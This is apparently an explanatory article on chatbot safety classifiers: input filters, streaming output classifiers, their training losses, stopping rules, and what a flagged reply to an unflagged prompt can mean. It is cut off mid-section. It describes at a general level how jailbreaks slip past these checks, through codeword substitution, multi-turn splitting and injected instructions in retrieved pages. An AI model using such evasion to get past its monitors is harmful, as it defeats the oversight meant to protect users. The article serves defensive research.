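# Output classifiers as a second check on AI chatbots, and what their flags reveal about missed attacks

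## What does an input filter see, and what does an output classifier see?

An output classifier is a program that judges whether the text an AI chatbot writes is harmful. Companies that run chatbots often use one as a second check after an input filter, which reads the user's message before the chatbot answers. Both are usually machine-learning models that are smaller than the chatbot and learn from examples marked harmful or harmless. The harms range from insults and sexual content to instructions for making weapons.

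Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, but some users get around this training with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or arranging a request so that the model gives help it was supposed to refuse.

### The path of a request

The input filter reads the prompt, which is the text sent to the model, and may block it, in which case the user gets a stock refusal. Otherwise the model starts its reply, called the completion. It may refuse on its own, or it may answer, writing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The output classifier reads the completion, usually called the output, either once it is finished or while the model is still writing it. A classifier that reads during writing is called a streaming classifier, and it can stop the reply partway. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such defences, count a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past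 both the model's own training and the classifier.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured how much refusal training, an input filter and an output classifier each reduced harmful answers. Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack a guarded version of its Claude chatbot, and the researchers replayed a sample of those attackers' prompts. A model with no refusal training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered that to about 14%, adding an input filter lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions until some of the harm had gone. The attackers were also trying to get around refusals, so the small effect of refusal training is weak evidence of how well it handles a blunt request from an ordinary user.

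### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier scores text, typically from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more confidence that the text is harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores at or above it.

Suppose an operator tests an output classifier on 1,000 harmless completions and 20 harmful ones, with the threshold at 0.8. The classifier flags 5 of the harmless completions and 15 of the harmful ones. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 5 in 1,000, or 0.5%. Its miss rate, the share of harmful items it fails to flag, is 5 in 20, or 25%. When the operator lowers the threshold to 0.5, the classifier flags 30 harmless completions and 18 harmful ones, so the false positive rate rises to 3% and the miss rate falls to 10%.

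The share of flags that are right depends on how common harm is, as well as on these two rates. Markov, Zhang and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, 2022). At that frequency, 100,000 items contain 40 harmful ones. The imaginary classifier, with its threshold back at 0.8, would catch 30 of them and wrongly flag about 500 other items.

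### Why the prompt is a poor guide to harm

A harmless question can get a harmful answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that is asked how to buy a tiger in America and advises stealing one from a zoo. The reverse happens when a model responds to a dangerous request with a refusal or with general information of no practical use.

Dual-use requests, which have both innocent and dangerous uses, fall in between. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two prompts that asked o3, an OpenAI model, for the same technical figures on igniting a firework composition from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full. The other opened by asking plainly how to do it, and o3 refused. An input filter has the same difficulty with such requests. Flagging both prompts would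 turn away licensed pyrotechnicians, while passing both would mean that safety depends on what the model then writes.

OpenAI responded by training GPT-5 more on the safety of its answers than on the apparent intent of the request. GPT-5 can answer fully, give a high-level answer that leaves out the operational detail, or decline and point to an alternative. With a model like that, the completion is even harder to predict from the prompt. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of dual-use requests, also found that some models change their behaviour after only a minor rewording of the request.

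*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) converted prompts and answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and tested how well simple scores computed from them separate safe exchanges from unsafe ones. On BeaverTails, a public dataset of questions with labelled answers, prompt-only scoring reached 0.68 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 when the comparison covered only safe and unsafe answers to matched prompts. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the same prompt can't show which of two answers to it is unsafe. But the drop does suggest that much of the apparent skill of prompt-only scoring comes from detecting risky topics. Answer-only scoring was only a little better, at 0.59 to 0.62, so simple scores computed from the answer are also weak at separating safe exchanges from unsafe ones.

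People find completions hard to judge too. For *WildGuard* (2024), a set of open moderation tools, Rao, Han and colleagues had three annotators label each exchange for harm in the prompt, harm in the completion, and refusal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.55 on prompt harm, 0.50 on completion harm, and 0.72 on refusal. Refusal is separate from harm. For example, if a user asks how to kill (stop) a Python process, an explanation and a needless refusal are both harmless completions.

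Harm may also build up over a long conversation. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions, or that gradually move a friendly exchange towards a dangerous subject. An input filter that reads only the latest message may find nothing wrong with any single message. A filter that reads the whole history has a better chance of catching these attacks, but it has to process more text.

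The user may not have written the harmful text. Chatbots now read web pages, files and the results of other programs, where a third party can plant instructions. This is called prompt injection, and a filter that checks only the user's message would miss it. Coverage differs between products. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that its moderation service checks what the model sends to outside tools and what the tools return, where these appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names and descriptions.

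### What the completion leaves out

An output classifier has the great advantage of reading the text that would do the harm. But some output classifiers read only the completion, and many completions make little sense without the rest of the conversation. For example, "Yes, but double the second quantity and leave it overnight" could be about baking bread or making something dangerous.

A classifier that sees the completion without the prompt can flag harmless text and miss harmful text. Markov and colleagues point out that "I will kill you" counts as violent under their labelling rules, yet may be acceptable in fiction. A classifier without the prompt cannot know that the user asked for a scene in a crime novel. Missing harmful text is more worrying. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got a model to replace the names of sensitive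 chemicals with innocuous words. Someone with the prompt could decode the completion, but a classifier with only the completion saw ordinary text. Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguises can still be recognised from the completion alone.

Sharma and colleagues anticipated this problem. They trained their input filter to block prompts that try to set up a code or otherwise make the answer unintelligible without the question. The output classifier could miss such answers, so the defense against these attacks depended on the input filter catching the setup.

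### Three ways to arrange the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues used separate classifiers for input and output. The input filter reads the prompt and gives one judgement. The output classifier reads only the completion and, at every token, gives a new score that estimates whether the whole text will turn out harmful.

Meta's Llama Guard can check both user messages and chatbot replies. The operator gives it a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction saying which side to assess. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that first word serves as the score. To check both sides, the operator runs it twice with different instructions. When it assesses a reply, its input includes the user's message, so it does not have the blind spot just described.

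An **exchange classifier** first judges the prompt alone, then reads the completion along with the prompt as each batch of tokens arrives. This differs only slightly from the Llama Guard arrangement. Cunningham and colleagues built their exchange classifier by having an input filter continue reading into the completion, with no extra training for the new task. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), an open model, is similar in that it reads the prompt and gives a verdict at every token of the completion. But it gives no verdict on the prompt alone, so it is an output classifier that also reads the prompt.

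Cunningham and colleagues had people attack both the exchange classifier and the separate pair, with thresholds set so that each system refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it drew substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The separate pair had 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate.

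That is encouraging, but the numbers are small. At the separate pair's rate, we would expect about four breaches in 226,000 attempts, so a count of two could easily be luck. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read completions than the separate output classifier did, and needed about 50% more compute, so some of the gain may come from the model's size rather than from seeing the prompt. The two systems also guarded different versions of Claude, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

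### A short history

In August 2022 OpenAI released its Moderation endpoint, a free service that reports whether a piece of text is sexual, hateful or violent, or encourages self-harm. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) presented it in *New and improved content moderation tooling* as a way for developers to guard their applications against misuse. OpenAI later rebuilt it on GPT-4o so that it could also judge images (OpenAI, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*).

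Inan and colleagues released Llama Guard in December 2023 because they thought moderation tools of this sort suited chatbots poorly. None treated judging a user's request and judging a chatbot's reply as different tasks, each enforced a fixed policy, and outsiders could not retrain them. On the team's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.953 at judging replies, against 0.769 for OpenAI's service, on a measure where 1 is perfect. That test set used Llama Guard's own categories, which gave it an advantage. On OpenAI's test data, which consists of prompts, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher.

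Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers followed in January 2025 with a narrower aim, to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which language models use to generate training examples. Anthropic's public account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then let the public attack a demonstration version. Five days passed before anyone got it to answer all eight forbidden questions. By the end, four participants had done so, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most harmful questions in a subject area.

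The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, came out in January 2026. It combines the exchange design with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations the chatbot has already computed while writing.

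### The four possible verdicts

With a verdict on the prompt and a verdict on the completion, every exchange falls into one of four cells.

| | Completion not flagged | Completion flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt not flagged** | Ordinary traffic, along with any harm that both checks missed | **Second-layer flag** |
| **Prompt flagged** | A false alarm on the prompt, or a harmful request that the model refused or answered safely | Both checks found something |

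A service that blocks every flagged prompt has no entries in the bottom row, because the model never answers those prompts. The row has entries only if the operator lets the model answer anyway. OpenAI's service allows this. When a developer requests moderation results with the answer, the model answers as usual and the developer gets separate verdicts on the input and the output. With an exchange classifier, the verdict on the prompt alone serves as the input filter, and a second-layer flag means that the same classifier changed its verdict after reading some of the answer.

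The important cell here is the top right, where a prompt got past the input filter and the completion then looked harmful. The cause may be a jailbreak or something more ordinary, such as a mistake by the output classifier. This way of sorting exchanges predates most of the tools above. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) sorted chatbot exchanges into the same four groups and focused on harmless queries that drew toxic replies.

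Published figures on real conversations seldom show how often a classifier flags a reply to an unflagged message, because they count prompts and completions separately. In *WildChat* (2024), a collection of ChatGPT logs, at least one of two classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages and 6.58% of replies. Those totals are consistent with many flagged replies to unflagged messages, or with none. In *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection drawn from several chatbots, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2.9% of user messages and 3.2% of replies. If each message had one reply, at least 0.3% of exchanges must have had a flagged reply to an unflagged message. Such counts also depend heavily on the classifier. WildChat's two classifiers flagged 8.12% and 6.05% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%.

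## How does a streaming classifier decide to stop an answer midway?

A streaming classifier scores an answer again after every token or small batch of tokens, and a stopping rule determines from those scores whether the answer continues or is cut off. Scoring is the harder part because the classifier has to judge unfinished text, while most training examples have a single label for the whole answer. An answer labeled "harmful" might have three harmless paragraphs before the dangerous one, and the label doesn't show where the harm starts.

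### Why ordinary training gives a harmless opening a score of 0.5

The simplest way to train a streaming classifier is to give every token the label of the finished answer. Suppose two answers in the training data begin with the same sentence about laboratory ventilation. One then explains some chemistry in general terms and is labeled 0, for harmless. The other gives a working procedure for something dangerous and is labeled 1. The tokens in the shared opening have a target of 0 in one answer and 1 in the other.

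Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a penalty called the loss. The usual loss, binary cross-entropy, is −log(s) when the label is 1 and −log(1 − s) when the label is 0, where s is the score. The shared opening occurs with both labels, so its combined loss is −log(s) − log(1 − s), which is smallest when s is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues use a case like this to explain how ordinary training pushes the score towards 0.5 throughout the opening, although nothing in it is harmful.

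The best score is 0.5 only because there is one answer of each kind. If nine in ten training answers with that opening were harmful, the best score would be 0.9, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.8 would stop the answer at a remark about ventilation. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, point out that copying an answer's label back to its earlier words marks even "I" and "The" as unsafe when they begin a harmful answer.

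Another simple option is to train a classifier on finished answers and then run it on unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tried this with four ordinary classifiers in *From Judgment to Interference*, and all four performed worse. When the largest read complete answers, it caught 92% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. When it judged the same answers as they grew, it caught 98% of the harmful ones but wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless ones.

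### Keeping the highest score so far

Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier of the 2025 Constitutional Classifiers against the finished answer's label at every token, but they changed what the loss compares with that label. As Cunningham and colleagues describe the method, training starts with the score at the current token and gradually switches to the highest score so far:

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\, s_t + \omega \max_{k \le t} s_k$$

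Here $s_t$ is the score at token t, $p_t$ is the value that the loss compares with the label, and ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

Training on the highest score so far matches how the classifier is used, since an operator who has stopped an answer at one token can't reconsider at the next. It also lowers the scores on harmless openings. In a harmless answer, a high early score stays in the maximum and adds to the loss at every later token. In a harmful answer, a low early score adds to the loss only until the harm arrives and the score rises. Suppose a harmful and a harmless answer share their first 20 tokens, each continues for another 80, and the classifier scores those 80 correctly in both. The total loss is then smallest when the shared opening scores 20/120, or about 0.17.

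The switch is gradual because a maximum passes the training signal back through only the highest-scoring token, which can make learning difficult.

### Averaging over 16 tokens and weighting the suspicious ones

Cunningham and colleagues changed the training of the linear probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ in two other ways. The probe first computes a raw score, z, which can be any positive or negative number. A function, σ, then converts z to a number between 0 and 1, so a raw score of 0 becomes 0.5.

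One change is to average the raw scores over the last M tokens, with M set to 16:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The probe averages its scores, so it flags an answer only when several tokens in a row score high. Otherwise, one token with an unusually high score could be enough to flag the whole answer.

The other change is to give some positions in the answer more weight in the loss than others:

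$$L=\sum_t w_t\, \mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy and y is the label of the whole exchange. The weights add up to 1, and positions with higher averaged scores get more weight. τ controls how uneven the weights are. A very small τ puts all the weight on the most suspicious position, and a very large one weights every position equally. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

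A small example shows how the weighting treats a harmless opening. If three positions have averaged raw scores of −4, −2 and 3, σ turns them into 0.02, 0.12 and 0.95. If the answer is harmful, a plain average of the three losses is 2.06. Nearly all of that comes from the two low scores, which were correct, so plain training would push them up. With the weights, the third position gets 99% of the total and the loss is only 0.07, so training leaves the opening alone. If the answer is harmless and the 0.95 is a false alarm, the plain average is 1.06 and the weighted loss is 3.03. The weighting therefore penalizes a confident false alarm heavily, which suits a system where one flag ends the answer.

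Cunningham and colleagues tested each change on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get weapons-related information out of a model, with thresholds set to the same 0.1% rate as in their test of the exchange classifier. Attacks succeeded most often against the probe trained with neither change. Each change helped by itself, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones. Using both changes also worked better than the highest-score-so-far method, with or without the gradual switch.

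The comparison used a linear probe, so it doesn't show that the older objective was a bad choice for the full-sized classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained. Cunningham and colleagues also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even on the last token, so the tests show that the new training catches more harmful answers but not that it catches them sooner.

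### Labelling each token from the onset

Both of Anthropic's methods use one label per answer. The alternative is to label each token, which requires finding the onset, the point where the harmful content begins. Tokens before the onset get the label 0, and the rest get 1. If a harmless answer and a harmful one share an opening, the tokens in that opening then get the label 0 in both.

The onset has to be found in a very large number of answers. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, the Qwen team at Alibaba did this for Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open streaming classifier, by cutting each unsafe answer short at every possible point and having models write continuations from there. A classifier that reads complete texts then scored the results. The team marked the onset at the earliest point from which most continuations were unsafe, provided that a language model acting as judge agreed.

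Astroware AI, the company that makes HaloGuard, defines the onset as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe. If an answer begins with a refusal and then gives the procedure anyway, the onset is where the procedure starts. For its first set of training answers, Astroware had a language-model judge quote the first unsafe passage in each, then located the quotation. It left out answers on which two judges disagreed. For a second set, it generated the harmless opening and the harmful continuation separately, so it knew exactly where the onset was.

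Astroware also gave extra weight to the tokens within 16 of the onset, to teach the classifier when to flag as well as whether to flag. Each of those tokens counted five times as much as the others in the first round of training and three times as much in the second. In a 200-token answer with its onset in the middle, the fivefold weight gives those 33 tokens about half of the total weight.

Onset labels are useful only for training answers that start harmlessly. In Astroware's first training set, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so labelling them from the onset was the same as copying one label to every token. The classifier trained on this set learned largely to judge the prompt instead of the answer. When Astroware tested it on answers that turned harmful partway through, it first flagged them a median of 40 tokens before the onset. In the second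 set, about half of the unsafe answers start harmlessly, and every safe answer is paired with an unsafe answer to the same prompt.

Li, Sheng and colleagues labelled individual words. They first tried comparing how likely a safety-trained model and an uncensored one were to write each word, then asking a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, but rejected both methods after checking the results by hand. Instead, they had a language model mark the harmful sentences, then labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful and the remaining words as harmless. They trained a classifier called the Streaming Content Monitor on the resulting dataset, FineHarm, which contains 29,000 prompts and answers.

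The rule is crude, since the noun "water" in a harmful sentence gets the same label as the name of a poison. Li, Sheng and colleagues compensate by also training on the label of the whole answer. A second scorer, which they remove after training, judges the finished text, and an extra term in the loss ties the two together:

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log\left(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\, c_{\text{tok}}\right)$$

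Here $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the score for the finished answer and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest token score in it. If the finished answer scores 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score is 0.9 instead, the penalty falls to 0.09. The formula doesn't penalize high token scores. When the finished answer scores 0, the penalty is 0 however high the token scores are, so training has to rely on the token labels to keep false alarms down.

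F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags) into one score out of 100. Removing the extra term lowered F1 from 97.9 to 92.5 for the medium-sized classifier, but only from 97.5 to 96.1 for the largest and from 95.6 to 94.8 for the smallest.

### Discouraging the score from falling

In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) wanted the benefits of token labels without having to make any, so they trained their classifier, also called Kelp, with one label per answer and three assumptions about how harm unfolds. The classifier reads the internal activations of the chatbot it protects and keeps a running memory, which it updates quickly when signs of harm are strong and slowly when they are weak.

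The first assumption is that answers begin harmlessly and end as labelled. Li, Wu and colleagues set the target to 0 for the first ten tokens of every answer and to the answer's own label for the last ten. The second is that the score should change rarely, so the loss adds the average size of the change from each token to the next. The third is that the score should not go down once harm has begun, so the loss adds a further penalty for each fall. (The formula in the paper has the two scores the other way round, which would penalise rises if the scores measure harm, but the accompanying text clearly describes a penalty on falls.)

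If a harmful answer's score climbs from 0 to 1 without dropping, the sizes of its changes add up to 1 wherever the climb happens, and there are no falls to penalise. If the score goes up to 0.8, down to 0.3 and then up to 1, the sizes add up to 2, and there is also a fall of 0.5 to penalise. The loss therefore favours a single rise but doesn't determine where it happens, which the classifier has to learn by comparing many harmful and harmless answers.

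The three assumptions helped a lot on one test and modestly on others. Li, Wu and colleagues trained the same classifier with and without them. On WildGuard prompts, the classifier trained without them had an F1 of 84 when judged only by its score on the last token, but 51 when a single flagged token anywhere counted as a stop. With them, the figures were 85 and 83. On a second set of prompts, S-Eval, the any-token figure rose only from 90 to 92. The assumptions also worked poorly without the running memory. Adding them to a simpler classifier that lacked it lowered its any-token F1 on WildGuard from 50 to 41.

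Li, Wu and colleagues had a language model find the first harmful word in each harmful answer in Kelp's data, and it fell within the first ten words in only 1.25% of cases. In Astroware's first training set, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the start. Kelp's data came from ordinary open models, which often start with a disclaimer, while many of Astroware's harmful answers came from models with weakened safety training, which start helping at once. A successful jailbreak could produce either kind of answer. If it makes a model help at once, the harm begins in the first ten tokens, which Kelp's training trains the classifier to treat as harmless. Li, Wu and colleagues found on S-Eval that performance improved as they lengthened these fixed stretches from one token to six, and fell when the stretches became too long.

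### Forecasting where the answer is heading

Kavumba and colleagues train their classifier, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. If a chatbot has promised the steps for building a bomb but hasn't given any yet, a classifier that looks for the point where harmful content begins may still rate the answer safe. StreamGuard should give it a high harm score.

To make a training target for an unfinished answer, they have four language models each write four continuations. Another classifier scores the 16 completed texts from 0 to 1, and the average becomes the target:

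$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} O_m$$

Here $O_m$ is the harm score of the m-th completed text. If 4 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the others score 0, the target is 0.25. The last token of the answer gets the real label instead of a forecast.

The score of 0.5 for the shared opening sentence about ventilation was also a forecast, but a poor one, because it depended on which two answers happened to be in the training data. Kavumba and colleagues instead sample what several models would plausibly write next. If most models would continue the sentence harmlessly, its target is low even when the actual answer turned out harmful.

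The forecast still depends on which model writes the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues used only a Llama model, the classifier stopped 93.8% of harmful test answers on time, compared with 85.9% when they used only a Qwen model. Continuations from models that refuse a lot will make risky openings look safe. The scores are also affected by mistakes in the classifier that judges the continuations, which in this case was another version of Qwen3Guard.

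Kavumba and colleagues contrast their method, StreamGuard, with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which they describe as detecting text that is already unsafe. But if *HaloGuard 2.0* describes the Qwen procedure correctly, that method also samples continuations and marks the onset where most of them are unsafe. The two methods then differ less than the contrast between detecting and forecasting suggests, since Qwen3Guard-Stream learns a sharp boundary derived from a forecast, while StreamGuard learns the forecast itself. Learning the forecast has a practical advantage. Models divide text into tokens differently, but the forecast is attached to a piece of text rather than a numbered token, so Kavumba and colleagues could reuse the same targets to train classifiers built on other models. One built on a Gemma model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) judged answers better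 than the Llama version of similar size, with an F1 of 81.3 against 80.2.

### From scores to a stop

Suppose a classifier gives the first five tokens of an answer the scores 0.10, 0.82, 0.30, 0.74 and 0.79. These scores lead to different outcomes under four stopping rules.

| Stopping rule | Where it stops | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.8 or more | Token 2 | 0.82 is above the threshold |
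| Two tokens at 0.7 or more, not necessarily together | Token 4 | 0.82 and 0.74 both count |
| One token at 0.975 or more, or two in a row at 0.70 or more | Token 5 | 0.74 and 0.79 are next to each other |
| Average of the last three tokens at 0.7 or more | Never | The averages are 0.41, 0.62 and 0.61 |

The best rule here depends on what the answer says. If token 2 was the word "shoot" in harmless photography advice, only the three-token average correctly let the answer continue. But if token 2 began a dangerous instruction, only the single threshold stopped the answer in time. The average also takes longer to react. If a sixth token scored 0.80, the average would rise to 0.78 and the answer would stop there.

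Li, Wu and colleagues use the single-token rule for Kelp. The rule is demanding because one wrong score in a thousand tokens ends a harmless answer.

Li, Sheng and colleagues count flagged tokens anywhere in an answer and stop it when the count reaches k. As they raised k from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support. But wrong flags add up over a long answer. If a classifier wrongly flags one token in 500, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens will get two wrong flags on average, so a rule that stops at two would often cut it off.

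Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two flagged tokens in a row, and Kavumba and colleagues use the same rule to test StreamGuard. HaloGuard's rule, the third in the table, keeps the two-in-a-row test, with a threshold of 0.70, to catch answers that drift into harm, and adds the 0.975 test for a single token.

Astroware included the single-token test because it required any rule for its English classifier to be able to stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Rules that wait for a long run of high scores, or average over a window, did well on public tests, where harmful answers are mostly long, but they can't stop a one-word "yes" to a dangerous question. Astroware's multilingual classifier has this weakness because it needs three tokens in a row to score 0.675 or more. Astroware chose the English thresholds by trying many combinations on the same six tests it reports results for, which could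 inflate the results. But when it chose them on one half of each test and measured on the other, F1 was 83.3 instead of 83.6.

When their probe is running, Cunningham and colleagues use an exponential moving average rather than the average they used in training. Each new score moves a running figure a fixed fraction of the way toward that score, so the system stores only one number per answer instead of the last 16 scores.

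### Stopping too soon and stopping too late

*HaloGuard 2.0* points out that streaming adds two kinds of error to the usual false positives and misses. The classifier can stop an answer because its opening looks suspicious when the rest would have been safe, or it can stop a harmful answer only after the user has read the harmful part.

Ordinary scoring is poor at showing whether a classifier stops answers too early or too late. A stop on a harmless answer counts as a false positive whether the classifier misjudged the whole text or reacted too soon to its opening. The timing of the stops helps to distinguish these errors. In one intermediate version of HaloGuard, 37.4% of the false positives came within the first three tokens of the answer, when there was little to judge. Late stops are even harder to detect, because stopping a harmful answer counts as a success even if the user has already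 read nearly all of it.

StreamGuard aims to stop an answer before its harmful part begins. The user then sees no harmful text but may lose a harmless introduction. Nobody can check afterwards what the model would have written. To find out whether such stops were justified, an operator would have to let the model finish some of the answers out of the user's sight.

### How early do the systems stop?

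The most direct measurements come from Kavumba and colleagues, who used 813 unsafe answers from the Qwen team's own test set. Each answer is labeled with the sentence where the harm occurs, and they counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of that sentence. They also used a test called XSTest to measure how often each classifier wrongly flagged safe answers to alarming-sounding questions.

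| Classifier | On time | Late | Never stopped | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, largest version, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, largest version | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the worst of the 16 continuations | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the mildest of the 16 continuations | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

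StreamGuard does better than Qwen3Guard-Stream because it misses fewer harmful answers. Among the answers each one stopped, the share of late stops is almost the same. The last two rows show the effect of changing the training target. The classifier stops sooner but flags more safe answers when the target is the worst continuation, while with the mildest continuation it waits longer and late stops more than triple.

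The standard for "on time" is generous, because a stop at the very first token counts. Every answer in the set is unsafe, so a classifier that stopped everything immediately would score 100%. The last column is a check against this. The test is also a weak measure of how well classifiers catch harm that appears late in an answer, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the examples.

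Li, Sheng and colleagues report that their monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of the tokens on average. It caught about half of them within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. The harmful answers in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, counted from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm begins. Stopping there is much better than waiting for the end. But harmful words are spread fairly evenly through these answers, so many users would already have seen some harmful text, though probably not a complete set of instructions.

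Kelp's tests record whether it flagged an answer, not how early. Li, Wu and colleagues report that Kelp cut a chatbot's share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%, but they replaced every flagged answer with a refusal. A live service can't take back the words it has already sent. In one example from the paper, the score stays between 0.24 and 0.48 during an opening disclaimer, climbs from 0.53 to 0.80 as the answer turns towards planning an attack, and goes above 0.9 when the technical steps begin. A threshold of 0.8 would have stopped that answer at about the right moment, but one example can't show how often this happens.

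Li, Wu and colleagues also found that a classifier's timing may not carry over to another chatbot. When they trained Kelp on one model's answers and used it to guard another, it did slightly worse overall, and the gap was widest when a single flagged token could stop the answer. Training on a larger model from the same family worked nearly as well as training on the protected model, but training on a model from a different family worked notably worse. The researchers suspect that models differ in how they refuse and how they divide up text, which shifts the point at which signs of harm appear.

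Training a classifier to catch harm midway through an answer can also make it less accurate overall. Astroware's second round of training taught HaloGuard to notice harm that begins partway through, but lowered its F1 on ordinary tests, so the company released a model whose parameters are the average of the first-round and second-round versions. In an earlier trial of this averaging, the averaged model had an F1 of 81.0 and caught 47.6% of the cases in a test where harm began mid-answer. The second-round model caught 72.6% of those cases, but its F1 was 76.3. Astroware suggests that an operator who values early stopping over overall accuracy may prefer a model closer to the second-round version. All of these systems let through the tokens between the onset of harm and the stop, unless the operator holds back a short stretch of text before showing it.

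## What does it mean when the answer is flagged but the request was not?

At least six different things can cause a second-layer flag, so a flag doesn't prove that someone has found a new jailbreak. The table gives an imaginary example of each, for a service whose output classifier looks for instructions on making poisons.

| Cause | Example | What to look for in the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| New jailbreak | A user disguises a request for a way to make a banned pesticide, and the model explains it | The request is harmful once someone puts it in plain words, and unusual wording or layout hides this |
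| Harmful request that the filter missed | A user asks for the same procedure openly, and the filter scores the prompt 0.74 against a threshold of 0.8 | Anyone reading the prompt can see what the user wants |
| Innocent request, answered too freely | A user asks why the pesticide kills bees, and the model goes on to explain how to make it | The harmful part goes beyond the question |
| Instructions in a retrieved document | A user asks for a summary of a web page, and planted text in the page makes the model add the procedure | The instruction is in the page and not in the user's message |
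| False alarm on the answer | The model lists the symptoms of pesticide poisoning for a nurse | The answer gives no help with causing harm |
| Different policies or thresholds | The input filter covers only weapons, while the output classifier covers all poisons | Each verdict is right under its own rules |

More than one cause can apply to the same exchange. To tell the causes apart, a reviewer needs the whole conversation, any documents the model read and the scores from both classifiers.

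### Is the answer really harmful?

It makes sense to read the answer first, because a harmless answer rules out the first four causes at once. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes a manual review of answers flagged by automated safety tests during development. The reviewers found that the flags were overwhelmingly false positives or cases that weren't egregious. The real failures mostly followed explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, often for fiction, so they needed no jailbreak. Google was reviewing its own models on test prompts and gave no counts, so the review is weak evidence of the mix of false positives and real failures in live traffic.

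*HaloGuard 2.0* describes three kinds of false alarm, which show up in different ways. In a lexical false alarm, the score jumps at an innocent word, such as "coke" when it means the drink. In a boundary false alarm, the answer discusses a dangerous subject at a permitted level of detail, such as explaining how a type of software attack works so that engineers can defend against it. In a prompt-driven false alarm, the classifier reacts to the question and flags the answer almost as soon as it starts, before it contains anything to judge.

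Flags triggered by the prompt are especially misleading here, because the operator will assume they are about the answer. Astroware tested for them with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt, but only one turned harmful partway through. The version of HaloGuard from the first round of training flagged both answers in 45.8% of the pairs and neither in 40.4%. It got the other 13.9% right, and it never flagged only the safe answer. A classifier that was reading the answers badly would sometimes make that mistake, so Astroware concluded that this one was judging the prompt. If such a classifier flags an answer after the input classifier passed the request, the flag means only that the two classifiers disagree about the prompt.

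The score on the first token of the answer can help identify these cases. In an intermediate version of HaloGuard, that score was 0.59 for safe answers that the classifier went on to flag and 0.24 for safe answers that it let through.

### Did the user disguise the request, or did the filter just miss it?

If the answer is harmful, the reviewer has to work out what the user was asking for. It can be hard to tell a jailbreak from an ordinary request that the filter missed, because a small change of wording is enough to get past many filters. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, which differed only in how openly they stated the aim.

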